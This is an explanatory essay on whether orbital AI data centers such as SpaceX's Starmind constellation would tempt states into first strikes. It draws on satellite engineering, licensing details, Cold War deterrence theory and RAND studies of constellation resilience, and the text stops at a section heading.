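# Would Strategically Vital AI Data Centers in Orbit Create Incentives to Strike First?

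## Orbital data centers and what a first-strike incentive is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a constellation (a group of satellites run as one system), that carries AI chips, processes data in orbit and sends the results to the ground. Companies in the United States and China want to build them because the right orbit offers almost constant sunlight, while power, land and permits for data centers on the ground are getting harder to get. In November 2026, the United States licensed the largest plan so far, a constellation of up to one million satellites called Starmind, from Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

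A first-strike incentive is a reason to attack before the enemy does, or before the enemy becomes too strong to attack. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War for bombers and nuclear missiles. It could apply in orbit if a state came to depend on satellites that a rival could destroy. The rival might gain by attacking early in a crisis, and the owner might expect this and act early too. Hardly any orbital data centers exist, so nobody can tell from experience whether they would create this pressure.

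### What the satellites consist of

*AsterMind V1* (2026), a paper on computing in orbit, divides a computing satellite into a payload, which holds the processors and storage, and a bus, the body of the spacecraft, which supplies power, cooling, communications and orbit control. In a video that Quartz (2026) quoted, Musk described his version as "a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links. He thinks it is easier to design than the Starlink internet satellites SpaceX already builds, because it doesn't have their complicated antennas.

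According to SpaceX's *Starmind* page, AI1, the first Starmind model, will stand 20 meters tall and stretch 70 meters from tip to tip, and its chips will draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Quartz puts the panels' output at 250 watts per square meter, so supplying the peak draw would take about 600 square meters of panel, more than two tennis courts. That is enough for roughly one rack of computers. *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) reports that SpaceX is building AI1 around a space version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet with 72 AI processors. SpaceX would need more than 8,000 such satellites to match a one-gigawatt site on the ground.

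A satellite has no surrounding air or water to carry off its heat, so it has to radiate the heat away. A surface at 60 °C radiates about 0.7 kilowatts per square meter from each face, so shedding 120 kilowatts takes about 85 square meters of two-sided radiator, and more to offset the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. AI1 will pump liquid through its radiator, with spare loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. SpaceX presents this system as an advantage because it needs no chillers or cooling towers, but it also makes each satellite dependent on large, thin surfaces.

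Satellites in these designs pass data to one another by laser. *AsterMind V1* puts Starlink's present links at up to 200 gigabits per second and the next generation's at 400. A link carries less data over a longer distance because less light reaches the receiver. Link capacity matters most for training, the process of building an AI model, in which thousands of chips may have to exchange partial results continually. Inference, or running the finished model to answer or act, can often be done on a single satellite.

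Starmind's traffic will pass by laser to Starlink satellites, which will relay it to ground stations, according to the application as summarized in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites. Someone who wanted to disable Starmind could therefore target the computing satellites, the Starlink satellites that carry their data, or the ground stations.

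### Why designers choose a dawn-dusk orbit

Nearly all planned orbital data centers would fly in low Earth orbit, which extends to an altitude of about 2,000 km. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and spends roughly a third of that time in shadow, running on batteries. A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, which keeps the satellite in sunlight nearly all the time.

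The satellite stays over dawn and dusk because the Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane turns just under one degree a day, or 360 degrees in a year, so the orbit keeps pace with the Sun. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the plane would keep its direction among the stars while the Earth traveled round the Sun, and after three months the satellite would be flying over noon and midnight.

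*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a design study, assumes such an orbit at 1,000 km and treats the sunlight there as continuous. This is slightly idealized, because satellites, especially in lower orbits, pass through Earth's shadow on each circuit for some weeks around one solstice, so they need some battery. The gain is still large. *When to compute in space* (2025) gives the sunlight above the atmosphere as 1,366 watts per square meter, undimmed by weather, and adds that a low orbit keeps launch costs and signal delays down.

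Rival fleets that need constant sunlight would crowd into the same narrow family of orbits, so an attack on one could take place near others and near other countries' satellites. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first Starmind satellites would pass just below Canadian ones. An attacker would not find the Starmind satellites hard to locate, since SpaceX told the FCC that it publishes their predicted positions, including planned maneuvers, on a public website to avoid collisions.

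### What is in orbit and what companies plan

Very little AI computing hardware is in orbit. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, a chip that draws less than a kilowatt and that ground data centers use by the thousand. Starcloud used the chip to run Gemma, a small Google language model, and to train NanoGPT, which is smaller still.

China was the first to launch computing satellites in quantity. In May 2025 the company Adaspace and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, launched the first twelve satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation. The satellites are linked by laser and can together perform about five quadrillion operations a second, roughly the output of a few H100 chips. Adaspace plans a total of 2,800. So far the constellation is meant mostly to process images and measurements in orbit, where satellites collect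 them, which is useful but far from training a large model.

The other programs are designs and filings. Google's Project Suncatcher would put its own AI chips, called TPUs, on satellites in dawn-dusk orbit, with two prototypes due in 2027. Google's engineers have sketched a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of its center, close enough for very fast laser links. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), a study of how bright such satellites would look from the ground, lists applications before the FCC for up to 88,000 satellites from Starcloud and 51,600 from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, in addition to SpaceX's million. Riley notes that Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026, at a valuation of $2.3 billion.

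About 14,000 satellites were active when SpaceX applied, according to Scientific American, and about two thirds of them belonged to SpaceX. A full Starmind would have about 70 times that total.

### The Starmind license

SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, for orbits anywhere between 500 and 2,000 km. On November 25, the FCC's Space Bureau approved a narrower range, allowing up to one million satellites in six shells, or bands of altitude, between 500 and 1,002 km. To keep the license, SpaceX must have one satellite operating by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. A satellite counts only once it is working in its assigned orbit, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). If SpaceX misses a deadline, it loses the authorization, according to Riley. SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from deadlines.

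The largest condition concerns debris. The bureau accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, where drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings dead hardware down fairly soon. Four of the six shells begin at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must file a final plan and have its license modified before it uses them. SpaceX also asked to park some dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun, instead of bringing them down within five years, but the bureau postponed that decision because it lacked information. The condition affects most of the project because, as Canales (2026) observes in *Starmind*, SpaceX's layout places nearly all the satellites above 600 km.

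The license covers only a backup radio, used to track and command a satellite whose laser links have failed. The bureau did not judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense, and it did not require a bond that SpaceX would forfeit if it built nothing. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) notes that nothing in the order shows that any Starmind satellite is operating. Musk has said that the first AI1 could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027, and SpaceX plans to produce them by the thousand from late that year.

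There are good reasons to doubt the larger numbers. SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of orbital compute (processing capacity, measured here by the power it draws) every year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, the giant rocket that Starmind depends on. If each carried 100 tons, they would add about one gigawatt a year at SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, or just under 7,000 satellites. At that rate, SpaceX would need about fifteen years to reach the 100,000 satellites that the license requires by 2035. The launches permitted so far therefore fall far short of the plan, though regulators can clear more and later satellites may provide more compute per ton.

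Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, and cites four independent cost models in which computing in orbit costs one and a half to more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. He discloses that he once worked at Viasat, which petitioned against the license. But SpaceX has also been cautious when the law required it. Satellite Today's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company warned investors its orbital computing plans were unproven and might never make money.

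### First strikes, deterrence and escalation

First-strike stability exists when neither side in a crisis would gain enough by attacking first to be tempted to do so. American bombers in the early 1950s are a classic example of instability. They stood in the open on a few bases, some within easy reach of the Soviet Union, and a surprise raid could have destroyed much of the force on the ground. That gave Moscow a reason to strike early and Washington a reason to launch its bombers before Moscow struck. Missile submarines eased this pressure from 1960 on because an enemy could not find them all and so had much less to gain by striking first.

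A little algebra shows what the temptation depends on. A government compares three outcomes: N if nobody attacks, F if it attacks first, and S if the enemy does. It puts the chance of an enemy attack at p. Striking first looks better than waiting when

F > (1 − p) × N + p × S

which, as long as being struck is worse than peace, is the same as

p > (N − F) / (N − S).

Suppose peace is worth 0 and being struck first is worth −100. If striking first still means a ruinous war, worth −60, the government should hold back unless it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 percent likely. If striking first would cripple the enemy, and so be worth −20, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The enemy is making the same calculation, and each side's suspicion increases the other's. These numbers are invented, and no government decides on war with a formula, but the formula separates how likely an attack seems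 from how much difference it makes to go first, which people often confuse.

A pre-emptive attack is one that a government makes because it thinks the enemy is about to attack, so p in the formula is high. The usual example is June 5, 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. All pre-emption has this weakness because the attacker has to guess the enemy's plans.

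A preventive attack does not depend on such a guess. The government attacks now because it expects the balance of power to be worse later. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would eventually have a nuclear bomb, although Iraq did not yet have one. Here p may be close to zero, but N has changed because the government expects peace to lead to an outcome it cannot accept. War can then look better than waiting, even if the enemy has no plan to attack. A race for advanced AI could produce similar fears without a crisis.

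Deterrence means discouraging an attack, either by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim. A time-locked safe deters robbers this way because the clerk can't open it even at gunpoint. Deterrence by punishment threatens severe retaliation. During the Cold War, neither superpower could have stopped the other's missiles, so each relied on its ability to destroy the other in return. In orbit, an operator that keeps plenty of spare satellites is practicing denial, while a government that promises to answer an attack there with strikes on the attacker's bases is relying on punishment. The threat of retaliation has to be believable, which is harder to achieve when the initial attack destroys machines rather than killing people.

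A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent, spreads to new kinds of targets or draws in more states. On August 24, 1940, German crews bombed central London, apparently by mistake. British bombers raided Berlin the next night, and within two weeks the German air force had shifted its attacks from airfields to London. Satellites carry a particular risk of unintended escalation, which strategists call entanglement. When the same satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, or both soldiers and civilians, an attack meant to disrupt one use also threatens the other.

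### The means of attack

A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying satellites, their links or their ground stations. Those aimed at the satellite itself go by the name of anti-satellite, or ASAT, weapons. The main kinds are these:

- A direct-ascent missile flies up from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and smashes the satellite into fragments.
- A co-orbital weapon is itself a satellite, which maneuvers close to its target and then rams, grabs or disables it.
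- A laser can blind a satellite's sensors or, with enough power, damage its solar panels and other parts.
- A high-power microwave weapon overloads the electronics.
- A jammer drowns a radio link in noise, and a spoofer feeds the receiver a false signal.
- A cyberattack breaks into the software of the satellites or of the ground systems that control them.
- A strike on ground stations, by missile or sabotage, cuts satellites off without touching them.
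- A nuclear explosion in space damages many satellites at once and leaves radiation that goes on wearing out others.

### Where opinions divide

People draw three different conclusions about these satellites as targets. Some hold that satellites which are valuable, easy to find and hard to protect invite attack, much as the bombers did on their open airfields. Others expect an attack to be pointless against an operator with thousands of satellites, which could absorb losses and replace them from spares or new launches, a process planners call reconstitution. Still others think the exposure could be useful, because a state whose AI chips fly within a rival's reach might hesitate to rush recklessly toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This third view draws on a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which states would deter such a rush by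 threatening to sabotage the AI projects involved. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how badly a state would suffer without its orbital compute, how much of a constellation an attacker could disable and how fast, and whether the prospect of debris would deter the attacker. People also disagree about whether falling behind in AI would give a government enough reason to attack early, and whether a fight that began in orbit would stay there.

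## The view that valuable, exposed satellites invite attack

Strategists worried that satellites were tempting targets long before anyone proposed putting AI chips in them. Forrest Morgan (2010) described this concern in *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the American armed forces. Satellites add greatly to American military power and are hard to defend. Rivals know this, and more of them are acquiring the means to degrade satellites, so Morgan thought that stability in space might be eroding. In a war, both sides would have reason to strike early. The rival would gain most by disabling American satellites before they helped American forces find and hit targets, and the United States would gain most by destroying the rival's counterspace weapons before the rival used them.

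Morgan took the theory from nuclear strategy, and it doesn't fit space perfectly. Eric Sayers, reviewing Morgan's study, notes that the prospect of catastrophic destruction is largely missing when deterrence fails in orbit. Fear of catastrophe did much to restrain the nuclear powers, so in one respect the problem is worse in space, where a government might take risks with some satellites that it would never take with its cities.

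Military thinking in China and Russia partly supports this worry. CNA (2025), an American defense research organization, argues that even a temporary advantage in space could create decisive opportunities elsewhere, and predicts this could make China harder to deter. Stein (2026) writes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Russia regards destroying American satellites as part of the opening salvo of a nuclear war. This is weaker evidence about a crisis short of nuclear war, because a government that has already decided to fire its missiles has little reason to worry about provoking anyone.

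### When striking first looks cheaper than waiting

The inequality for first strikes becomes simpler if peace costs nothing. Say that striking first costs a state *a*, and that absorbing the enemy's first strike costs it *b*. If the state puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, waiting costs it *p* × *b* on average. Striking first then looks cheaper when

p > a/b.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He wanted planners to judge a new weapon partly by how it changed the critical risk for both sides. When the threshold is low, a government may find it reasonable to attack on ambiguous evidence, which any warning system sometimes produces.

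The figures in this table are invented, and serve only to illustrate how the threshold moves.

| Situation of the state deciding | a | b | Threshold a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side depends on orbit | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| It depends on orbit, and striking first saves its satellites | 60 | 200 | 0.30 |
| Only its rival depends on orbit | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Both depend on orbit, and striking first saves its satellites | 30 | 200 | 0.15 |
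| It depends on orbit, and striking first saves nothing | 160 | 200 | 0.80 |

A state with nothing important in orbit has the same 60 percent threshold as in the earlier example. If it comes to depend on satellites whose destruction would add 100 to its losses, it would lose 200 by being struck first, and the threshold falls to 30 percent. The rival's dependence on satellites can also lower the threshold. If destroying them would weaken the rival's reply, a state that strikes first might lose 30 instead of 60, which lowers the threshold to 30 percent even if that state has no satellites to lose. When both sides depend on satellites, the threshold falls to about 15 percent.

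A state's own dependence adds to the temptation only if striking first would save its satellites. If the state attacks the enemy's ASAT weapons but misses most of them and loses its satellites anyway, *a* rises along with *b* and the threshold climbs to 0.8, so dependence makes the state more cautious than it was before. With these figures, a first strike has to save more than two fifths of the satellites' value before dependence makes attacking more attractive.

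Ellsberg's own example had the same structure as a fleet of exposed satellites. He asked whether the United States should place medium-range missiles in Europe, in fixed, unprotected positions where they would be slow to fire. A surprise attack could destroy most of these missiles, so they would do little to deter Moscow from striking first, although many people thought that more missiles must mean more deterrence. They would do great damage if Washington struck first, so they would make waiting more dangerous for Moscow and striking first more attractive to Washington. Each side's critical risk would therefore fall. An orbital data center that helped its owner plan strikes or run missile defenses could have the same defect, since it would be powerful if its owner moved first but useless if the owner waited and lost it.

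### How suspicion grows

The threshold matters only in comparison with *p*, which is a guess about someone else's intentions. In a 1958 paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how such guesses interact. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and that fear gives the other more reason to shoot.

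Schelling then worked through this spiral mathematically and found that, in its plain form, it doesn't occur between calculating opponents who know the basic odds. Their fear of each other has no effect until it is strong enough to make both attack. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 20 percent for each, both still prefer to wait. Each knows that the other has made the same calculation, so fear of the other's fear adds nothing. If the chance for either side is well above 50 percent, say 80, both attack at once.

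The spiral returns when governments must rely on imperfect warning. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its enemy then has reason to do the same. Each side's chance of attacking now rises with the other's, and these chances may level off or keep rising, depending on how strongly the two sides react.

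A second invented example connects this to the threshold. Suppose each government starts with a 10 percent chance of attacking by mistake, and at each step adds to that 10 percent four fifths of the chance it assigns to an enemy attack. The total rises from 10 percent to 18, then to about 24, 29.5 and 34, and would eventually settle at 50. Two governments with thresholds of 60 percent would avoid war. If reliance on satellites had cut their thresholds to 30 percent, they would go to war at the fourth step, when the total reaches about 34. Calmer governments, which added only half of the chance they assign to an enemy attack, would settle at 20 percent, below both thresholds.

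Knowing the other side's threshold also raises *p*. A state that sees its rival come to depend on exposed satellites can infer that the rival now needs less evidence of danger before it attacks. The state should therefore think an attack more likely, and the rival can reason the same way about the state.

Not every contest works like this. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) found in a model of bargaining that aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive when the losses from fighting are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, toughness by one side tends to make the other back off. A fight among satellites might meet both conditions, because it could begin without killing anyone. But the losses would be small only if the fight stayed in orbit, and a government that expected it to spread would have to consider the losses from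 a larger war.

There is some evidence of reciprocal fear among real governments. Breaking Defense's *Fearing US hostility, Russia could escalate early in a space conflict* (2025) reports on a RAND study, written for the US Space Force, that describes Russian fears of an American first strike in space as "inflated" and finds Moscow increasingly willing to take risks. In the model, an inflated fear is a *p* that is too high, and it is just as dangerous as an accurate fear if the government acts on it.

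### Which side would attack what

In a crisis, a state that depended on orbital data centers would want to destroy the counterspace weapons that threatened them. Its rival would want to attack the data centers or their links to users. In a contest between two space powers, a state could easily have both motives.

*A Framework of Deterrence in Space Operations* (Flanagan, Martin and colleagues, 2023), another RAND study, warns that ASAT weapons stationed in orbit could create "use or lose" pressure. An enemy can track and attack such a weapon, so its owner may have to use it early or lose it. The enemy, in turn, may have to destroy it early to protect the satellites it threatens. Missiles on the ground create similar pressure if an enemy could destroy them before launch. The study adds that large arsenals of ASAT weapons may make war in space look inevitable, which would raise *p* directly.

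Well-hidden ASAT missiles may therefore be less provocative than exposed ones. The dependent state has less to gain by attacking weapons it can't find, as when the threshold rises to 0.8. Its satellites are no safer, though, and the rival is still tempted to attack them. By this reasoning, orbital weapons are the worst arrangement, and both leading space powers show interest in them. Asia Times reports that the American military is advocating orbital interceptors to defend its satellites, while Chinese patents and procurement records show work on autonomous pursuit, capture with nets and coordinating several satellites.

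Flanagan also told Breaking Defense that American talk of an aggressive counterspace strategy might only encourage China or Russia to strike first in a crisis, because American forces depend so heavily on space. He thought this especially true until the Pentagon's planned network of many small satellites is in place. The first strike could also be jamming or another reversible attack, which Flanagan and colleagues judge the hardest kind to deter because attackers expect a weaker response. The victim would then have to decide whether the jamming was the whole attack or the start of a larger one.

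### Orbital compute as a target

Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, in 2026, Nimra Javed applies this argument to orbital data centers. Javed starts from the drone attacks on data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, which showed that computing infrastructure can become a physical target in war. Moving data centers into orbit would place them among satellites that armies already have reasons to jam, hack, dazzle or disable.

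Javed's most useful point is that a government that lost an orbital data center to an attack might mistake the loss for part of a campaign against all its space systems, and respond accordingly. Javed proposes settling the legal status of these satellites before a war and keeping crisis channels open to their operators, partly to prevent such mistakes. The mechanism is plausible and fits Schelling's account of warning systems prone to false alarms, but no attack on an orbital data center has tested it.

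A rival's incentive to attack would depend on what the satellites did. Missile defense is a likely use because it requires computers to process huge amounts of data within minutes. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, is due in 2028 and will make missile defense far more data-intensive. It also reports that some specialists think data centers in space could be appealing targets for anti-satellite weapons. In the same article, John Hyten, a retired general who once ran US Strategic Command, says he expects the armed forces to build data centers on their own land if local governments ban new ones. This suggests that the military needs more compute, but leaves open whether it needs that compute in orbit.

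University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) makes a commercial case for orbital data centers as a way for the United States to keep its lead in AI without overloading its power grids. Satellites that did this would matter a great deal to the country's economy and future. But they might matter little to a battle next week, and an attacker who wanted a military advantage in a crisis would care mostly about the battle. Fear of losing the AI race could also motivate an attack, but that motive is preventive, and the model leaves it out by assuming that a state loses nothing by staying at peace.

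### Value, exposure and speed

The argument that these satellites invite attack holds only if losing them would hurt the owner badly, an attacker could disable enough of them, and both the attack and the harm would come quickly enough to affect the fighting.

If the satellites have little value in war, the owner's *b* stays near its old level and the rival gains nothing by hitting them. The same holds if they are valuable but the attacker can reach only a few. Speed also matters. If an attack takes weeks, the victim has time to strike back with most of its strength intact, so the attacker loses almost as much by going first as it would by going second. Then *a* approaches *b*, and the threshold approaches 1. The owner may also have time to move its most important computing to the ground.

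The argument holds only if all three premises are true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had a 70 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the argument would have only about a one in three chance of holding.

Some specialists think military planners accept the premises too easily. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, complain that planners and even senior leaders assert an advantage in moving first without explaining what they mean by it. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, goes further and calls the common belief that attackers have the advantage in space a misperception. Townsend argues that this belief leads states to rule out ways of reassuring one another and to pursue self-defeating policies.

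### Whether the danger lies in the satellites or in the fear

Townsend's complaint is close to the most serious objection to this view. Gallagher and Sankaran argue in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* (2023) that the worst instability comes from states' reactions to what they think others might do. They think a sober look at the hardware would often justify much less alarm.

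During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other's anti-satellite activity. In 1970 the Pentagon put its nuclear-tipped anti-satellite system on Johnston Island, in the Pacific, on standby, and some officials hoped that Moscow would see this as restraint. The Soviet Union stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapon in 1971, and Washington concluded that the signal had worked. Yet a 1972 Soviet military appraisal still listed the Johnston Island system as active, along with another American program that Washington had cancelled. Later in the decade, some American analysts took flashes of light as evidence that the Soviet Union had begun testing a laser against satellites, but the Defense Department decided that the flashes probably came from a burning gas pipeline.

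Misreadings like these can lead countries to develop weapons. Gallagher and Sankaran cite a 2022 RAND study of Russian and Chinese reactions to ten American actions. It found a clear link between the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Russian requirements for new weapons, including anti-satellite weapons. But across all ten cases, the evidence that American actions drove Russian and Chinese ones was only modest. Gallagher and Sankaran think a wider choice of cases would have strengthened that evidence, which may be right but hasn't been shown.

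The objection also implies that a remedy would have to address the threat rivals see in the satellites, as well as the satellites' vulnerability. American planners expect to make missile-tracking satellites less tempting targets by spreading the sensors over many spacecraft. But Russia and China see missile defense itself as the threat, so Gallagher and Sankaran expect them to respond to a more resilient network with other countermeasures. Rivals could react the same way to orbital data centers if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that the data centers served missile defense.

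The hardware still matters, because although a government's suspicions determine its *p*, the losses it weighs depend partly on what the weapons can do. Gallagher and Sankaran accept much of this. They doubt that better ASAT weapons would lead China or Russia to start a war of choice. They worry more about a crisis, when a satellite might fail and its owner might wrongly conclude that an attack had begun. They admit that estimates of how much these dangers have grown are informed speculation.

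Such a mistake is easy to imagine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space* reports that when a Russian satellite hit an Iridium communications satellite in 2009, US Space Command learned of the collision from Iridium. In a very large constellation, single failures would be routine. If one percent of a million satellites failed each year, the operator would lose about 27 a day. A single loss would not start a war, but frequent failures would make the first hours of a careful attack harder to recognize, and a cluster of ordinary faults during a crisis might look like an attack.

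The war in Ukraine offers a partial test of whether valuable, exposed satellites invite attack. Shortly before the invasion in February 2022, Russia used malware to destroy Viasat customers' terminals on the ground. It then tried to jam Starlink, until SpaceX changed the software. In September, a Russian delegate told a United Nations meeting that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could be legitimate targets. Satellites were providing Ukraine with communications and images it badly needed, yet Gallagher and Sankaran found no destructive attack on a satellite in the first ten months of the war.

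They take this as support for a 1985 warning by Ash Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary, against assuming that a state will use its ASAT weapons without a sound reason. The case is weaker than it appears, because Russia wasn't at war with the country whose companies owned most of these satellites, and destroying one would have risked bringing that country in. Russia also had little to gain, since Starlink already had several thousand satellites, and Gallagher and Sankaran reckon that losing one in a thousand would have made hardly any military difference.

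## The view that large constellations remove the gain from striking first

People who think a rival would gain little by attacking orbital data centers expect a large constellation to survive the loss of individual satellites, as Starlink does. When a Starlink satellite fails, another soon passes overhead to serve its users, and the network carries slightly less traffic. Numbers matter because operators can do little to protect an individual satellite, which follows a predictable path and has only minutes to dodge a missile.

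On this view, striking first gains little because the attacker can destroy only a small share of a large constellation. Suppose a country can fire 50 anti-satellite missiles before its enemy can react. If the enemy relies on ten large spy satellites, the attacker can fire five missiles at each and will probably destroy them all. But if the enemy relies on 7,000 small satellites, about as many as Starlink had in 2024, 50 hits destroy only 0.7 percent of them. The attacker has then used up its surprise and is at war with an enemy whose network still works. In the earlier inequality, the satellites barely raise the owner's *b* or lower the rival's *a*.

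The case is stronger if the operator can replace lost satellites. If an attacker destroys *k* satellites a day and the operator launches *r*, the constellation shrinks by *k* − *r* a day, and it doesn't shrink if *r* is at least *k*. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense, expects anti-satellite weapons to become "increasingly marginal" because rockets that can launch at short notice will let operators replace disabled satellites sooner.

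A bolder version of this view, which is more a guess than a calculation, is that operators may launch satellites faster than an attacker can destroy them. Companies already put several thousand satellites into orbit each year, and no country has shown that it can destroy them nearly that fast. If an operator launched 3,000 a year, or about eight a day, an attacker that destroyed ten a day would need roughly ten years to eliminate a constellation of 7,000. This assumes that the attacker leaves the launch pads alone. SpaceX flies from a handful of sites in Florida, California and Texas, and a government willing to bomb them could stop most of the replacements, but attacking American soil would be a much graver step than destroying satellites.

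### Burdette's study of a war over Taiwan

In *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (2025), Zachary Burdette, a political scientist at RAND, examines how badly Chinese attacks on satellites would hurt the United States in a war over Taiwan. He wrote about surveillance, navigation and communications satellites, but his method also suits data centers. He separates dependence (how much worse American forces would fight without satellites) from resilience (how well the constellations would keep working under attack).

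Burdette thinks pessimists pay too much attention to whether a single satellite can survive. He compares this to judging Iran's threat to the world's oil supply by whether a missile can sink a tanker. A missile can sink one, but that doesn't show how many tankers Iran could sink, how quickly, or whether anyone would run short of oil.

To judge how much American forces depend on satellites, Burdette looks at three things they might have to do: sink the invasion fleet, defend the airspace, and strike targets on the Chinese mainland. Air defense needs satellites least. Hunting mobile targets on the mainland needs them most, but Burdette thinks the United States would do better not to try it. Sinking the fleet matters most, and its need for satellites falls between the other two. Submarines can do part of the job with their own sensors, and RAND estimated in 2017 that two submarine patrols in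 the Taiwan Strait could destroy an average of five transports a day. At that rate, China would lose half of its 78 military transports in eight days, though Burdette cautions that China's forces have improved a good deal since the estimate. Long-range missiles would let American crews stay farther from danger, but these missiles rely more on satellites to find ships and pass on their positions.

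He concludes that American forces need some access to space much more than they need undisturbed access. If a network can lose a fifth of its capacity and still carry the most urgent messages, an attacker gains little by removing that fifth, even on the first day of a war.

To assess resilience, Burdette compares five kinds of weapon by what each can reach, how many targets it can attack and how quickly. Direct-ascent missiles do well on reach. China has a working missile for low orbit, and its flight time of 5 to 15 minutes leaves a satellite little chance to move away. China has not shown a comparable ability against navigation and communications satellites in higher orbits, which a missile may need several hours to reach.

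The missiles do less well on cost. During the Cold War, the attacker had an overwhelming advantage: an American KH-9 spy satellite weighed 13,600 kg, while the interceptor that could destroy it might weigh only a dozen or so. Burdette estimates that a Starlink satellite and its launch cost between $2 million and $5.6 million. China's missile might cost $5 million to $11 million, a figure he infers from the price of similar ballistic missiles. At those prices, one missile for each of the 6,866 SpaceX communications satellites in orbit in 2024 would cost between $34 billion and $76 billion in total, and replacing the satellites would cost between $14 billion and $38 billion. The ranges overlap, so it is not certain that the defender has the advantage, but the attacker no longer has an overwhelming one. Some missiles would also miss, which would raise the attacker's costs.

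Speed may be the larger obstacle. Burdette calculates that China would need almost two years to destroy SpaceX's satellites at ten interceptions a day. American planners during the Cold War aimed to intercept six to ten Soviet satellites a week. The defender could also launch replacements. The American record for launching a satellite after receiving the order fell from 21 days in 2021 to 27 hours in 2023, and SpaceX has put 143 satellites into orbit on a single rocket. But ten a day is only an illustration. Nobody outside China seems to know how many anti-satellite missiles it has, and a country that had stockpiled them for years might fire hundreds in the first hours of an attack.

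The other weapons have different strengths, which the table draws from Burdette's assessment.

| Weapon | What helps the attacker | What limits it against a large constellation |
|---|---|---|
| Co-orbital satellites | They can reach high orbits | Fewer than a dozen Chinese satellites have shown suitable maneuvers, and one took four to six days to tow a dead satellite away |
| Jammers | They are reusable and make no debris | About eleven Starlink satellites are in view of Taiwan at any moment, so China would need several jammers in each area |
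| Lasers | They are reusable and make no debris | Each can attack only one satellite at a time, while it is overhead, and researchers suspect only five Chinese sites of having them |
| Cyberattacks | One success could disable a whole constellation | Finding a way into a well-defended network takes time and scarce skill |

Burdette judges that China could probably "degrade but not deny" American access to space. A long war might eventually wear the constellations down, but this could take months, and American forces would use the satellites in the meantime. He expects China to save its missiles for a few especially valuable military satellites and to rely on jamming and dazzling against the rest.

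He applies the same reasoning to China's satellites, which grew from 36 in 2010 to more than 1,000 in 2024. Almost 500 of them collect intelligence that could guide long-range strikes on American and allied forces, and the United States would struggle to destroy them quickly. This difficulty hurts American war plans but probably improves first-strike stability, because neither side could expect to blind the other in a single attack.

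His optimism depends on the United States continuing to pay for resilient satellites and for alternatives on the ground. Its armed forces were still building their own large constellations when he wrote, so they would have to rely on commercial ones. He also worries that some Chinese officers still believe an attack in space could debilitate the United States, and that China might start a damaging war because of this mistake. Large constellations can make a first strike futile, but they deter one only if the other government understands this.

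### Interference may work better than destruction

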